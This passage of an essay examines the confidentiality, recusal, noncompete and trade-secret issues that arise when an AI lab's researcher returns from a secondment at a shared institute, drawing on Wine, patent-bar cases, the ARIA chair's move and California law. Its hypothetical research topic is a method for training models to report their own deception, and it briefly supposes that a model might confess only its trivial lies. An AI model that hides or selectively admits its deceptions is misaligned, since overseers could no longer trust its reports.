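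Wine, free software that runs Windows programs on other operating systems, is stricter still. In *Legal issues for contribution code into Wine*, Julliard (2007) explained that anyone who had seen parts of the Windows source code could not write code for the project: "We can't afford to take any risks in that area." Wine's *Submitting Patches* applies this rule even to people who never signed an NDA. For certain components, however, Wine lets people who have seen the source declare it publicly and work on something else. Lab A could use that narrower rule more easily than a complete ban, which would deprive it of an expert it has paid for all year.

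Some standards bodies avoid the problem by refusing to accept confidential information. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, does not accept contributions that must be kept confidential, so participants can take what they hear back to their own firms and use it. If the institute had adopted that rule, the researcher could have returned to her old team without restrictions, but Lab B would probably never have mentioned its failed experiment.

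### Recusal, cooling-off periods and records

Lab A could keep the researcher off named projects permanently or for a cooling-off period. American courts have experience with such restrictions because patent lawyers sometimes read a rival's secret plans during a lawsuit and then return to writing patent applications for their own client. In one case, an interim order required a lawyer either to forgo reading the other side's most sensitive documents or to stay away from patents on the same kind of banking service until a year after the case ended.

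Judge Linn wrote in *In re Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas* that the information that triggers such a restriction, the activities it forbids, its subject and its length must all reasonably reflect the risk that someone will use a secret. He also wrote that courts should consider exemptions person by person, because a lawyer who only files paperwork is much less likely to use a secret than one who decides what to patent.

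Lab A could apply the same test. For six months, or until Lab B publishes, it might bar the researcher from choosing or designing experiments that train models to report their own deception, but let her repair code and work on other subjects. Lab A would then lose her judgement on the problem she knows best during that time.

Recusal works less well for people responsible for a whole organisation. On July 31, 2026, British officials learned that Matt Clifford, who chaired the public research funder ARIA, intended to join Anthropic. They agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit the company and would not use ARIA's information for its advantage. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked how the government would prevent even unintentional sharing, and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal.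 Clifford decided to resign two days later. The terms for his remaining two months also restricted ARIA itself, which could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the government every fortnight, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026).

An exit interview is much cheaper. The institute's lawyer can use it to collect the researcher's files, remind her of her duties and list the subjects on which she heard confidential information. Lab A needs to see this list, because deliberate ignorance would not protect the company. The list should therefore be general enough to reveal no secrets.

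Before the secondment begins, Lab A can make dated records of its independent work, including the experiments it plans and any doubts its staff have about them. This costs little beyond staff time. If the researcher's team had already noted that a model might confess only its trivial lies, Lab A could drop the method with much less risk. But the same records could help Lab B if they showed that the team had been enthusiastic about the method until the week she returned.

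### What Lab A may require in California

While the researcher is still an employee, Lab A can restrict her projects, files and meetings and require an exit interview, but it cannot make her sign a noncompete. In *D'Sa v. Playhut* (2000), a California appeals court held that an employer could not lawfully fire a worker for refusing to sign an agreement containing a void noncompete.

Most of these restrictions end when she resigns. She must still return files and protect trade secrets, but California's ban on post-employment restraints would almost certainly void a promise to avoid deception research at her next job. A broad NDA might also be unenforceable if it had the same effect, as in *Brown v. TGS*. Hrdy and Seaman (2024) propose changing the law further, so that any confidentiality agreement that extends beyond trade secrets is unenforceable unless the employer proves that it reasonably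 protects secret information and does not work like a noncompete.

A cooling-off period therefore protects Lab B only while the researcher stays at Lab A. If she leaves for another company a month after returning, that company can assign her to the confession method immediately. Lab B would have to rely on her NDA and trade-secret law.

### Whom a lab will choose to send

A lab that expects these restrictions may decide not to send its best researcher. Suppose Lab A would gain 10 units from the institute's work if it sent a senior researcher and 4 if it sent a junior one. It would lose 8 by keeping the senior researcher off her main projects afterwards, but only 1 by restricting the junior. Lab A would send the junior, because the net gain is 3 instead of 2, even though the institute would learn much more from the senior. If a narrower recusal halved both losses, the net gain would be 6 for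 the senior and 3.5 for the junior, so Lab A would send the senior.

Linn noticed the same conflict among patent lawyers, writing that the qualities that make a lawyer valuable to a client often also create the risk of misusing a secret. The companies behind the MCC computer consortium offered it many weak nominees, which suggests that firms do hold back good people. But they had other reasons to keep their best staff, and there is little direct evidence on how restrictions after a secondment affect whom firms send.

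The main counterargument is that companies already manage this problem whenever they hire from rivals. OpenAI, for example, has hired many people from Apple. Most new recruits cannot spend six months away from their specialty, so employers typically tell them to bring no documents and reveal no secrets, then let them work. Fisher Phillips' *4 Steps to Avoid Bet-the-Company Trade Secret Litigation* criticises Uber for not getting a signed promise to this effect from Levandowski, though it had other recruits from Waymo sign one.

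This is good evidence that labs can employ people who know rivals' secrets without walling them off completely. It does not show that doing so is easy, or that the recruits never use what they remember. A company that hires someone from a rival also gains an employee, which may justify the legal risk. Lab A, by contrast, already employed its researcher and has gone a year without her, so any restriction on her return adds to that loss. Her knowledge may also come from two rivals instead of one, and both know exactly when she went home. The counterargument is strongest against long, general bans and weakest against a short recusal from subjects on which she has heard a specific secret.

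### If she joins Lab B instead

If the researcher resigns at the end of her secondment and joins Lab B, she may discuss the failed confession method with her new colleagues, because Lab B owns that secret. The risk is then that she will disclose or use Lab A's secrets.

Several lawsuits become possible:

- Lab A could sue her for breach of contract or misappropriation if she revealed or used its secrets.
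- Lab A could sue Lab B under trade-secret law if Lab B used a secret that it had reason to know she was not free to share. If Lab B had broken a valid promise not to recruit her during the secondment, Lab A could also sue for that.
- Lab C could sue her or Lab B if Lab B used something that Lab C's staff had told her in confidence at the institute.
- The institute could sue her for breaking its NDA, whichever lab's information she misused.

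Fisher Phillips' *Lessons from the Waymo v. Uber Trade Secrets Trial* points out that Levandowski had no noncompete with Waymo, yet he and Uber still faced serious legal trouble. Lab B's position would be unusual because its own staff at the institute may already have lawfully heard some of Lab A's secrets. If Lab A's training change later appeared in one of Lab B's models, the labs could argue over whether it had come from the new employee or from an earlier meeting. But if Lab A had permitted use of the change only for safety tests, Lab B would have exceeded that permission either way.

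Lab B could reduce its risk by having her confirm in writing that she has kept no files, and by initially assigning her work that does not overlap with Lab A's secrets. She would face more risk in a state whose courts are more willing to restrict a new job. In 2002 a Connecticut court barred a former Avery Dennison employee from working for a competitor, partly because he knew about "dead ends" in Avery Dennison's research on writing instruments. Jones Day describes such injunctions as rare.
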